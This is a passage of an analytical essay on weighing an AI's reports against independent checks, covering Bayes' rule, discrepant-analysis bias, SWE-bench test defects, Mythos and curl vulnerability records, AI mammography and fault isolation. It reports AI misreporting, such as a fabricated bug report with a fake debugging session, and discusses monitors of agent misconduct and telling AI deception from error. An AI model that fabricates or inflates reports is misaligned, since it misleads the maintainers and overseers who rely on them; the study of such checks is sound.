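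The mature code helps because Hui and Walter's model assumes that each side has the same sensitivity and specificity in new and mature code. If the checker were perfect, the AI's sensitivity would have to fall from 83% in new code to 63% in mature code. If the AI were perfect, the checker's sensitivity would have to fall from 54% to 27%. Under the model, then, neither can be perfect. The counts fit an AI with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, a checker with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and faults in 40% of new modules and 10% of mature ones. The only other solution is a mirror image in which both sides are usually wrong.

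The method has to estimate six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two base rates. Each of the table's two columns supplies three independent numbers, since the fourth follows from the total of 1,000. These six numbers are just enough to find the six unknowns, but they leave none to test the assumptions.

Those assumptions could easily be false. Earlier reviewers will have removed many of the obvious bugs from mature code, so the checker's sensitivity may be lower there. The AI and the checker may also overlook the same subtle faults, whereas the model treats their misses on faulty modules as independent. Dawid and Skene's method has the same weakness. When more than 80 AI agents agreed on an OpenSSL flaw that did not exist, the method would have treated their agreement as a sign of accuracy and rated any observer who disagreed as less accurate.

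The FDA warns that different models of this type can fit the same data equally well but give very different sensitivities and specificities, and it recommends reporting the results under several models. It also says that estimates made without any ground truth are reasonable only in rare circumstances, such as when earlier studies have established how accurate the comparison test is.

### Why investigating only the disagreements misleads

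Most teams can establish the ground truth for some items if they spend enough time on them. It seems natural to choose the items where the AI and the checker disagree. Medical researchers used to do much the same in a practice called discrepant analysis, which statisticians argued over in the 1990s.

*Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998) describes the problem of a new test that detects infections the established test misses. Treating the established test as the truth means counting these correct detections as false alarms. An inaccurate standard can also make a perfect test appear to miss cases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are faulty, and the established check finds all of them but also flags 5% of the sound ones. It will flag 145 items, and a perfect new check that flags only the 100 faulty ones will seem to have a sensitivity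 of 69%.

In discrepant analysis, researchers try to correct this by running a third test on the disagreements and changing the established test's result wherever the third test contradicts it. Critics objected that this rechecks only the disagreements. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, calculated that the resulting bias usually makes the new test look more accurate than it is.

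An example from the FDA shows how this happens. In a group of 220 patients, 51 have a disease, though the researchers do not know which:

| New test | Established test | Patients | Have the disease | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The new test finds 44 of the 51 cases, so its true sensitivity is 86.3%. If the researchers send only the nine disagreements to a perfect third test and assume that the other 211 results are correct, they will believe that 46 patients have the disease and that the new test found 45, a sensitivity of 97.8%. The two tests also appear to agree on 99.5% of the patients, up from 95.9% before the correction. But both tests were wrong about seven patients whom the researchers never sent for the third test.

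The third test does not have to be accurate to improve the apparent agreement. Changing a result can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so the FDA points out that flipping a coin would also raise the figure.

Researchers can correct this by investigating some of the agreements as well. In this example, they could examine all 40 patients with two positive results and a random third of the 171 with two negative results. On average, that third would include two of the six hidden cases. Multiplying by three would give an estimate of six, and the calculated sensitivity would be about 86%. A single sample might easily contain none or four, so the result would still be uncertain, but it would not be biased towards the new test.

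Software projects can make the same mistake. A maintainer may look again at a bug that an AI reported and a test failed to confirm, but nobody investigates a bug that both missed. A team that records only how its disputes turned out will therefore overestimate the sensitivity of both the AI and the test.

The resolved disputes still help settle later ones. In the FDA's example, the new test was right in all five cases where it alone was positive. That fraction is relevant to the next such case if the patients are similar, although five cases are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%.

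Reporting only how often two tests agree avoids the false correction, but the figure is hard to interpret because it depends on the base rate. In the example, 90.9% of the patients who test positive on the established test also test positive on the new one. If the group had four times as many healthy patients, this figure would fall to 76.8%, even though neither test had changed.

### Tests that reject correct work

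Automated tests are the usual check on an AI's programming, but they can fail correct work. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, was for a time a standard measure of coding ability. The AI receives a description of a bug and the code that contains it, then writes a fix, which is checked with hidden tests. If the AI says it has fixed the bug but a test fails, that is the reverse dispute, so the specificity of the tests matters.

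In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes an audit of 138 of these problems. OpenAI chose the ones that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified any defect they reported. They found serious defects in 59.4% of the problems:

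| Defect | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests too narrow, rejecting correct fixes over details of how they work | 35.5% |
| Tests too wide, requiring features that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other defects | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A correct fix that uses any other name fails before the tests check what it does. Another problem comes from a change that fixed three bugs. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three, so an AI that does exactly what it was asked will fail.

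The 59.4% is a share of difficult problems, not of the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the 500 would be defective, and a model that solved every sound problem and no defective one would score about 84%. The leading score at the time was 80.9%, so many of the remaining failures may have been caused by faulty tests. The 59.4% is also not the share of correct fixes that the tests reject. A narrow test might accept most correct fixes if most programmers would choose the name it expects.

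The audit was also limited because OpenAI's engineers concentrated on problems that o3 often failed. This made them likely to find tests that reject correct work, but not tests that accept bad work. Discrepant analysis has the same gap. Passing a test was not always a sign of skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a detail recalled from the project's release notes, a parameter that the tests required but the description left out.

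The defects had survived an earlier review. In 2024, OpenAI chose the 500 problems from 1,699 after three experts had examined each one to screen out these kinds of defect. The later reviewers had the advantage of knowing that a strong model kept failing these problems. Repeated failure by a capable AI is thus a good reason to inspect a test, even one that has passed an earlier review.

### AI and human reviewers

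Good measurements of AI checkers are harder to find. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a summary of the report's findings, reports that monitoring systems caught more than 80% of artificial scenarios. This is a planted-fault test, so the figure may overstate how often monitors catch real misconduct by an agent that is trying to hide it. The figure is also hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, because a monitor can catch more misconduct just by flagging more activity.

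Human reviewers can do little to improve on an AI's answers. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers to judge 48 answers from GPT-4 on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers. The participants knew the AI was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online without using other AI systems. Half also received research suggestions from GPT-4.

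GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. After their research, the participants who had received its suggestions were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, so both groups would have done about as well by accepting every answer. Participants also became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong, though the increase was smaller than for right answers. Many took a failure to find contradictory evidence as confirmation, which is like trusting a clean test without asking whether it could have detected the fault. One participant, who accepted a wrong answer about evidence law, "saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer".

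Accuracy figures like these do not measure how many errors the reviewers caught. GPT-4 answered 36 questions correctly and 12 incorrectly. A reviewer who accepted every answer would score 75% with a sensitivity of zero. A reviewer who caught 6 of the 12 errors but rejected 6 correct answers would also score 75%, with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 83%, and would be much more useful in a dispute.

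The participants were not specialists, and GPT-4 is an old model, so experts checking a current system could do better or worse. But the study is a good reason to have checkers reach a verdict before they see the AI's, although Recchia and colleagues did not test this. Sometimes a checker needs the AI's report to know where to look. In that case, a team can at least mix in false reports, so that the checker has a reason to look for errors and the team can count how many the checker misses.

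Some checks have no measured error rate. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk.

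METR's agreement is only modest evidence that the risk was low. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could easily have missed whatever Anthropic had missed. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. Researchers could measure the sensitivity of such an assessment by training several models to have hidden aims, mixing them with ordinary ones and counting how many the evaluators identify. But an aim that developed unnoticed during training might be harder to find than one trained in deliberately.

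## Weighing the report against the check

Once a team has rough error rates for the AI and the checker, it can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely a fault is given both results. The rule is easiest to use with odds. A 3% chance of a fault is odds of 3 to 97, and odds of *a* to *b* are a probability of *a* / (*a* + *b*).

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Write F for "the item is faulty", S for "the item is sound" and R for "the AI reports a fault". Then

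P(F | R) = P(F) × P(R | F) / P(R)

P(S | R) = P(S) × P(R | S) / P(R)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(R) and leaves

P(F | R) / P(S | R) = [P(F) / P(S)] × [P(R | F) / P(R | S)].

The odds that an item is faulty after the AI's report are the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the AI gives that report for faulty items than for sound ones. For a report of a fault, this ratio is the AI's sensitivity divided by its false alarm rate (1 − specificity).

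Ungar's example about built-in tests also applies to an AI. Suppose 3% of items are faulty, and the AI detects 95% of faults but also raises false alarms on 10% of sound items. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, so a fault report raises the odds of a fault from 3 to 97 to 28.5 to 97, a probability of 23%. More than three-quarters of the fault reports are false, even though the AI detects nearly every fault, because sound items far outnumber faulty ones.

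Ungar describes the 10% as the share of systems diagnosed as faulty that are good. His formula correctly uses it as the share of good systems that the test calls faulty. People often confuse the two, but they are very different. If only 10% of the systems diagnosed as faulty were good, fault reports would be right 90% of the time and the formula would be unnecessary.

Now suppose a checker examines the items that the AI reported. The checker misses 30% of faults and passes 95% of sound items, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32. The odds fall from 28.5 to 97 to 9 to 97, which is 8.5%. The same calculation with 20,000 items looks like this:

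| | Faulty items | Sound items | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 600 | 19,400 | 3% |
| The AI reports a fault | 570 | 1,940 | 23% |
| The check then finds nothing | 171 | 1,843 | 8.5% |

An item that the system reports as faulty but the check finds clean is still almost three times as likely to be faulty as one picked at random, because the report and the clean check together triple the odds of a fault.

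If the AI's false alarm rate were 1% instead of 10%, the report alone would bring the probability of a fault to 75%, and the same clean check would lower it only to 48%. A fault would be more likely than not after the clean check only if the false alarm rate were below about 0.9%, and few teams know the rate that precisely. An AI that correctly passes all 40 sound items in a test could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 9%, so the probability of a fault after the clean check could be anywhere from 9% upwards.

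The base rate matters as much as the error rates. In a batch where 30% of the items are faulty, tripling the odds of a fault raises them from 30 to 70 to 90 to 70, which is a 56% probability. The same AI and checker could therefore disagree in the same way about two items, with the AI probably right about the one from this batch and probably wrong about the other, from a batch with fewer faults.

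When the AI reports no fault and the checker finds one, the AI's report has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.90, or 1/18, and the checker's finding has one of 0.70/0.05, or 14. These nearly cancel out, so the probability of a fault is 2.3%, slightly below the base rate. A dispute is usually easier to settle when the checker has found something, but the checker in this example raises false alarms on 5% of sound items. A checker who can show other people a repeatable crash is much less likely to be wrong. If the checker raised only one false alarm in 10,000 sound items, the probability of a fault would be 92%.

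### When the errors are not independent

The second step of the calculation assumes that the AI and the checker err independently, so that among faulty items, the checker is as likely to miss the ones the AI reported as the ones it did not, and similarly for sound items. If this is false, the calculation should use the checker's error rates on items the AI has reported instead of the 30% and the 95%.

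In the example, the AI reports nearly all the faults, so the checker's miss rate on those faults must be close to 30%. That rate can be very different if the AI reports fewer faults. Suppose another AI finds only 30% of faults, but raises so few false alarms that its reports are also right 23% of the time. If this AI and the checker both find the obvious faults, the checker might miss only 10% of the faults the AI reports. A clean check then brings the probability of a fault back down to 3%. But if the AI mostly finds timing faults that the check cannot trigger, the checker might miss 95% of the faults it reports. The checker would then pass reported items at the same rate whether they were faulty or sound, and the probability would stay at 23%. The checker could miss 30% of all faults in either case, so its overall sensitivity does not show whether a clean result is strong evidence or no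 evidence.

A second clean result would lower the 8.5% to 2.8% if it were independent of the first. If both checks used the same test set and the same broken probe, the figure would stay at 8.5%.

### Clean checks do not distinguish mistakes from lies

Bayes' rule can also compare honest error and deception as explanations for a false report. If the reported fault does not exist, the checker in the example passes the item 95% of the time, whether the AI was mistaken or lying. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is therefore 0.95/0.95, or 1, so a clean check does not change the odds between them.

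For illustration, assume that one false report in 20 is a lie and that the clean checks are independent of each other:

| | Real fault | Honest error | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the AI's report | 22.7% | 73.4% | 3.9% |
| After one clean check | 8.5% | 86.9% | 4.6% |
| After three clean checks | 0.9% | 94.1% | 5.0% |

Clean checks make deception slightly more likely, but only because they make the real fault less likely. The probability of deception can never exceed 5% this way, however many checks come back clean. Someone who assumed at the start that half of all false reports were lies would end up at 50% on the same evidence. Repeated clean tests show a crew only that its computer was wrong, so if the crew concludes that the computer is lying, it is relying on its own prior opinion for that further step.

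The ratio would change if a liar's false reports passed the check more or less often than an honest reporter's. For example, an AI that could interfere with the test might make it show a fault, so a clean result would count slightly against deception. Otherwise, only evidence about the AI, not further tests of the equipment, can distinguish a lie from an honest mistake.

### How far a 94% track record extends

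The error rates in the example are assumptions. A team that reviews an AI's reports will often know what share of past reports proved right. That share already combines the base rate with the AI's error rates, so it can replace the 23% in the example.

Anthropic publishes a record of this kind for security flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software. As of November 2, 2026, it listed 37,966 candidate flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 to be valid, which is 94.2%, or odds of about 16 to 1. If a maintainer ran a check like the one in the example and found nothing, the odds would still be about 5 to 1 that the flaw was real.

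This works only if the disputed report resembles the ones that the firms reviewed, and many of the other 31,590 may not. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced, before anyone sorted them. The programme gives priority to flaws that seem critical or high in severity, so the firms do not review a random sample. In Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), the security company Echo warns that the rate may describe little more than the best candidates. Based on the counts alone, anywhere from 16% to 99% of all the candidates could be valid.

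There is some evidence against a steep drop. By May 22, the firms had reviewed 1,900 findings and judged 90.8% valid. If nobody has since revised those counts, a higher share of the 4,476 findings reviewed later was valid, at 95.7%. We would expect the share to fall if the firms were reviewing a fixed pool from best to worst. But the pool, which held 23,019 candidates in May, was growing, so the firms may have kept choosing the most promising of the newer candidates, some of them from other models.

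Prioritizing severe findings may not have inflated the rate much either. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported separately on findings that its model Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these and found 90.6% valid, almost the same as the overall rate. The less severe findings reviewed must therefore have been valid about as often, but there were only around 150 of them, and they were not a random sample.

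The definition of "valid" is also generous here. It includes bugs that someone else had already reported, and real bugs that a project is unlikely to fix because they affect code that attackers cannot normally reach. Including both is reasonable for judging whether Claude found something real, but less so for judging whether a maintainer needed to hear about it. Anthropic acknowledges that the firms can also be wrong.

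The 94.2% also doesn't show how often Claude raises false alarms on sound code. Bruce Schneier and David Lie made this point about Mythos in April, in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, noting that researchers had found similar models reporting plausible flaws in code that was already fixed. Calculating a false alarm rate requires a count of the sound code that the model examined and correctly left alone, which is not in the record. Without that count, nobody can predict how the 94.2% would change for a project with fewer bugs left to find.

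Some of the criticism of the record is weaker. About five months into the project, the security analyst Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixed findings in Anthropic's public ledger and 247 that were withdrawn or duplicates, which led him to question the true positive rate, then 91.4%. But a withdrawn flaw may still be real, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the bug turns out to be known already or when an edit to the details creates a new entry. Fixes also take time, so a low count of fixed findings is little evidence of how many flaws are real.

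In November, Anthropic lowered some of its totals after discovering that many of its reported findings were duplicates of its other findings. If the reviewed findings contain similar repeats, the 6,376 reviews are evidence about fewer than 6,376 distinct bugs.

### What curl confirmed

The curl project is a useful comparison because its maintainers publish their own verdicts. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, lead developer Daniel Stenberg (2026) describes a report the project received on May 6 from someone with access to Mythos. The model had analysed 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low in severity. The team considered another "just a bug" and the other three false positives.

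One in five is far below 94%, but five findings are too few to estimate a rate. The base rate of flaws was also unusually low. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone. The same AI should have a lower confirmation rate here even if its ability to tell good code from bad is unchanged.

A larger batch, of 45 claimed vulnerabilities, arrived in November, after curl joined OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning important open-source projects. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the maintainers confirmed five, classified 36 as ordinary bugs, decided that three were not bugs and found one completely wrong. That last report had the issue backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

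The maintainers confirmed 11% of the claimed vulnerabilities, but 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, which is close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard. Much of the gap between 94% and 11% probably comes from different definitions of success, since an outside firm could have judged many of the 36 bugs to be valid findings.

Curl's longer record shows the same thing:

| Reports to curl | Vulnerability | Ordinary bug | Neither |
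|---|---|---|---|
| Up to October 2024 (477 reports) | 15% | 19% | 65% |
| 2025 | below 5% | – | – |
| 2026, before the November batch | 15–16% in spring | about 43% | about 40% |
| November 2026 batch (45 reports) | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The first row comes from *curl bug-bounty stats* (Stenberg, 2024). Stenberg blamed the 2025 drop on the many poor AI-generated reports. The spring 2026 rate comes from *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), where Stenberg also says that almost every report now involves AI. The "neither" figure for 2026 is approximate because the vulnerability and bug figures cover slightly different periods.

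The share of reports that identified a vulnerability was about the same in spring 2026 as before the flood, but the share that identified any real problem had risen from about 35% to nearly 60%. A maintainer in 2026 who still relied on the 2025 rate would have put the odds of a vulnerability at 1 to 19 or worse, when they were closer to 1 to 5.5.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about definitions

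Some of curl's disputes were about facts. In May 2025, the project received a report of a serious flaw in its handling of HTTP/3, a protocol for transferring web pages. The report included a demonstration and the output of a debugging session, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026). But the function named in the report did not exist in curl, and the debugging session was fake. Searching the code for the function could have shown that the report was false, although Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on it.

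The disagreement over Mythos's five findings was instead about whether documented behaviour can be a vulnerability. The three that the team called false positives described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions. The software apparently behaved as the findings described, so running it again would not have settled the disagreement.

The probability that a report describes a vulnerability is the probability that the problem is real, multiplied by the probability that a real problem of this sort counts as a vulnerability. For the November batch, that is 41/45 × 5/41, or 91% × 12%. A good demonstration of the bug can bring the first figure close to 100%, and a clean check also affects it, but neither changes the second. More testing would therefore have done little to settle most of these 45 disputes.

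The second figure depends on who makes the decision. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lists examples of problems the project does not consider vulnerabilities, so reporters know at least some of the rules in advance. But by November, curl had started to apply a stricter standard to low-severity vulnerabilities, partly because its maintainers were overloaded, and was classifying more far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs. Some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Stenberg still considered the AI "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities", but it is hard to tell how much of the 11% is due to that eagerness and how much to the stricter standard.

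Disagreements over severity are similar, and they seem to be more common than disagreements over whether the flaw exists. Of the 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical by May, reviewers rejected 165 as invalid and accepted another 493 as real but rated them lower. Garrity later compared ratings for the findings in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had given those ratings to 51.3%.

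The reasons for a disagreement often lie outside the code. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Temporal Server, a program for running automated workflows, that Mythos rated critical because an attacker could control other users' workflows. The maintainers rated it low, at 2.3 out of 10. An attacker would first need a privileged internal credential, and could then affect only workflows they already knew about. Mythos could read the source code, but the maintainers knew how people deploy the program and who holds such credentials. Their rating therefore deserves more weight, though maintainers have a motive to play down flaws in their own work.

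These severity figures also suggest that early track records can mislead. Schneier and Lie cite Anthropic's April statement that contractors had reviewed 198 findings and agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. By May, reviewers had kept the high or critical rating for only 69% of the valid findings that Mythos had placed in those two categories. The two measures are not identical, but a team that had relied on the first 198 reviews would probably have trusted the ratings too much.

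### Breast screening

Medicine has a better way of finding out who was right, because a biopsy can show whether a suspicious area is cancer. In PRAIM, a German study, radiologists could use AI software that prompted them to reconsider scans they had passed. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 of them. The software came from the company Vara, and some of Vara's staff co-wrote the study.

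Two radiologists read each woman's scans separately. If a radiologist using the software judged a scan unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert called the "safety net" marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion. The AI rated 3,959 examinations suspicious enough for an alert. The alert appeared for the 2,233 of these that the radiologist had judged unsuspicious.

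| Outcome | Number | Share of alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Alert shown | 2,233 | 100% |
| Radiologist accepted it | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled for more tests | 541 | 24% |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 9% |

In these disputes, as in the worked example, the AI reported a problem after a human check had found nothing. The AI was right at least 9% of the time, which is close to the example's 8.5% only by coincidence. About 0.64% of all women in this part of the study had a cancer diagnosis, so when the AI raised an alert on a scan that a radiologist had just passed, the scan was still roughly 14 times as likely as average to show cancer.

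The 9% is a minimum because radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and no one yet knows how many of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to investigate after two to three years of follow-up. For now, the study has the same gap as a software project where no one investigates dismissed bugs. Each rejection could have correctly spared a woman unnecessary tests, or it could have missed a cancer that two people had the chance to catch.

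Eisemann and colleagues say that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. Some might have been found anyway, because a second radiologist read every scan and either radiologist could refer it for discussion. But the study's main comparison supports a benefit of about this size. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated 6.7 cancers found per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, a difference of 1.0. The 204 cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the comparison depends on that adjustment being adequate.

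A pathologist can confirm from a biopsy that abnormal cells are present, but not whether finding them helped the patient. Of the 204 cancers found through alerts, 61 (30%) were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do any harm. Among all cancers in the study, the share was 19%. Similarly, confirming that curl has a bug does not settle whether the bug should be called a vulnerability.

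PRAIM also recorded the reverse dispute. The AI tagged 154,891 examinations in its group as normal, but radiologists referred 8,032 of them for discussion. Those referrals led to 1,905 recalls and the detection of 20 cancers. The chance of finding cancer in a disputed examination was therefore about 1 in 400, lower than for an average woman in the study. Similarly, in the worked example, a strong all-clear from the AI outweighed a suspicion from a checker who raises many false alarms.

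However, the radiologists could see the "normal" tags before they read the scans, which may have made them less careful. The researchers also ran the AI on scans from the 201,079 women in the comparison group but did not show the radiologists its results. In that group, radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 scans that the AI classified as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 when they could see the tag. The numbers are small and the women were not randomly assigned to the groups, so the difference could have other causes. If the tag did influence the radiologists, they missed some cancers because of it, and the 1 in 400 figure overstates how reliable the AI's normal tags were. The safety net largely avoided this problem because it came only after the radiologist had reached a verdict.

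## Locating the fault by substitution and comparison

Error rates can show how likely a fault is, but not which part of the setup caused the AI and the checker to disagree. Engineers call the search for that part fault isolation, and they usually change one part at a time to see which change affects the problem. If a lamp goes out and a new bulb works in the same socket, the old bulb was probably dead. If the new bulb doesn't light either, the socket or the wiring may be at fault.

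### Eight runs

Suppose an AI reads a server's log and reports a disk error, and a checking program reads the same log and finds none. The team gets a second AI model, a second checking program and a second copy of the log, fetched afresh from the server. With two of each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. In each run the AI and the checker read the same copy, and the team notes whether they disagree. Four possible causes would give these results:

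| AI | Checker | Log | Cause: original AI | Cause: original checker | Cause: original log copy | Cause: original AI with original copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | original | disagree | disagree | disagree | disagree |
| original | original | new | disagree | disagree | agree | agree |
| original | new | original | disagree | agree | disagree | disagree |
| original | new | new | disagree | agree | agree | agree |
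| new | original | original | agree | disagree | disagree | agree |
| new | original | new | agree | disagree | agree | agree |
| new | new | original | agree | agree | disagree | agree |
| new | new | new | agree | agree | agree | agree |

If the disagreement follows the original AI, that AI may have misread the log, or it may be the only one of the four readers to notice a real error. The team can then check the lines of the log that this AI relied on and the others passed over.

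If the self-report and the check disagree in all eight runs, the cause is probably something that no swap changed. Both models may have received the same misleading instruction, or both checkers may use a narrower definition of "disk error". If the report and the check agree in every run, including the repeat of the original combination, the first disagreement may have been due to chance or an intermittent fault.

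The team should also record each verdict, because a record of only which pairs agree can be confusing. Suppose the original AI disagrees with the original checker, the new AI disagrees with the new checker, and the mixed pairs agree. The verdicts might show that the original AI and the new checker report an error while the other two do not. In that case, the verdicts are split two to two, and the swaps have not resolved the disagreement.

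When the AI and the checker work separately, the team can fill in the whole table with only four model readings and four checker readings. The team needs all eight joint runs if the checker uses something the AI produced, such as a reproducer.

### When two parts cause the trouble together

The last column of the table shows an interaction, a disagreement that occurs only when two particular parts are used together. For example, the original copy of the log may show a date as 03/04, which the original AI reads as March and every other reader reads as April. The new copy spells out the month. Replacing either the AI or the copy ends the disagreement, so a team that stops after its first successful swap will blame whichever part it replaced.

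Two separate causes produce the opposite problem. If the original AI raises false alarms on any log, and the original copy is damaged in a way that misleads any AI, the disagreement remains until both are replaced. It appears in six of the eight runs. Someone who swapped one part at a time, restoring the original after each test, would wrongly conclude that neither was at fault.

Because language models answer partly at random, the team should repeat each combination of AI and copy and compare the rates of disagreement. It should compare the combinations separately, because averages can make an interaction look like two moderate causes. Suppose the original AI and original copy together produce a disagreement in 90% of runs, and every other combination does so in 10%. Averaged over both copies, the rate is 50% with the original AI and 10% with the new one, a difference of 40 points. Averaging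 over both AIs gives the same difference between the copies. The separate rates show that the original AI does no worse than the new one on a clean copy, and that changing the copy lowers the rate by 80 points with the original AI but not at all with the new one.

A swap can also point to a part that has nothing wrong with it. In *Murphy Was an Optimist*, the Honeywell engineer Kevin Driscoll describes a program with three routines, A, B and C. After a trivial change to A, B began to misbehave, but the defect was in C, which nobody had changed and engineers had tested exhaustively. C's programmer numbered the bits in a word of memory from 0, but the compiler numbered them from 1, so an attempt to reach bit 0 landed 4,095 words further on. That was an unused spot in B until the change to A shifted B's position, and C's stray writes began to hit one of B's instructions. Restoring the old version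 of A would have removed the symptom but left the defect in C.

If the swaps suggest that the AI is at fault, the same method can help locate the error within its work. *CausalFlow* (2026) takes a failed run by an AI agent, replaces one step with a corrected version and reruns everything after it. A step counts as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns the failure into a success. This rule identifies too many steps as responsible when later steps involve chance. If an agent would succeed in 20% of reruns whatever it did at a given step, five replacements have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of producing at least one success, and the step would then count as responsible even though it didn't affect the outcome.

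The remedy is to rerun several times from the same point with the step unchanged, as a control, and check whether the replacement raises the success rate. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) comes closer to this by having the same model take the step again and measuring how far the whole distribution of outcomes shifts. It also includes a method for dividing responsibility among steps that interact. Its validation used artificial cases with known causes, so how well it works on real failures remains an open question.

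### Comparing readings that should agree

When a part is hard to swap, such as a sensor inside a running engine, engineers can compare readings instead. A residual is the difference between two values that should be equal, such as the readings of two thermometers in the same room, or a measurement and a prediction. It should be close to zero when everything works.

Two sensors give one residual, the difference between their readings, which can reveal a disagreement but not which sensor is faulty. If one thermometer shows 20 degrees and the other 25, either could be wrong. A third sensor gives three residuals, one for each pair. A single faulty sensor will affect the two residuals that include it and leave the third near zero.

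The third value can also be calculated from measurements of other quantities. In *A review of process fault detection and diagnosis*, Venkatasubramanian, Rengaswamy and colleagues distinguish hardware redundancy, which means extra sensors, from analytical redundancy, which uses known relationships between different quantities. These relationships can link readings taken at the same moment or at different times.

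In an invented example, an AI monitors a pump that draws water from a tank. It reads flow meter A, which shows 50 litres per minute, and reports that the pump is failing. A technician reads meter B, further along the same pipe, which shows 61, a normal rate. The tank has a cross-section of two square metres, so each centimetre of depth holds 20 litres. With the inlet closed, the level falls 31 centimetres in ten minutes, which is 620 litres, or 62 litres per minute.

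| | A − B | A − level estimate | B − level estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured residual (litres per minute) | −11 | −12 | −1 |
| Expected if only A is faulty | large | large | small |
| Expected if only B is faulty | large | small | large |
| Expected if only the level estimate is wrong | small | large | large |

The measurements match the row for a fault in meter A. The pump is fine, and the AI drew a reasonable conclusion from a bad reading, so replacing the AI would not have fixed the problem.

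Whether a residual is large depends on the accuracy of the instruments. If the level gauge can misjudge the fall by a centimetre, the estimate over ten minutes could be off by 2 litres per minute, so a residual of 1 litre per minute means little. Over a single minute, the same centimetre would put the estimate off by 20 litres per minute, enough to hide the whole disagreement. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues describe this as a general conflict, because a system that reacts quickly to faults also reacts to noise and raises more false alarms.

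The estimate also depends on the water leaving only through the pipe. If both meters showed 50 while the level implied 62, the gauge could be wrong, or the tank could be leaking 12 litres per minute. More sensors can help distinguish a faulty instrument from a fault in the equipment. *Distinguishing Sensor and System Faults by Utilizing Minimum Sensor Redundancy* (2017) concludes that, for quantities linked in a causal chain, this takes more than 1.5 sensors per quantity. Ten such quantities would need at least 16 sensors, compared with 30 if each had three. This saving depends on knowing correctly how the quantities are physically related.

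An early version of this method was for NASA's F-8, an experimental aircraft with computerised flight controls and pairs of identical sensors. In *Dual redundant sensor FDI techniques applied to the NASA F8C DFBW aircraft*, Chow, Willsky and colleagues (1976) used the difference between the two sensors in a pair to trigger a search for the faulty sensor. The search compared both sensors with estimates of the aircraft's motion from other kinds of instrument. A failure that affected both sensors equally would never trigger the search, so a timer also started the comparison at regular intervals.

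If an AI reports that a data transfer lost records and a checker reports that it did not, someone can count the records sent, stored and rejected without relying on either report. If no records were lost, the number sent should equal the number stored plus the number rejected.

### STS-124

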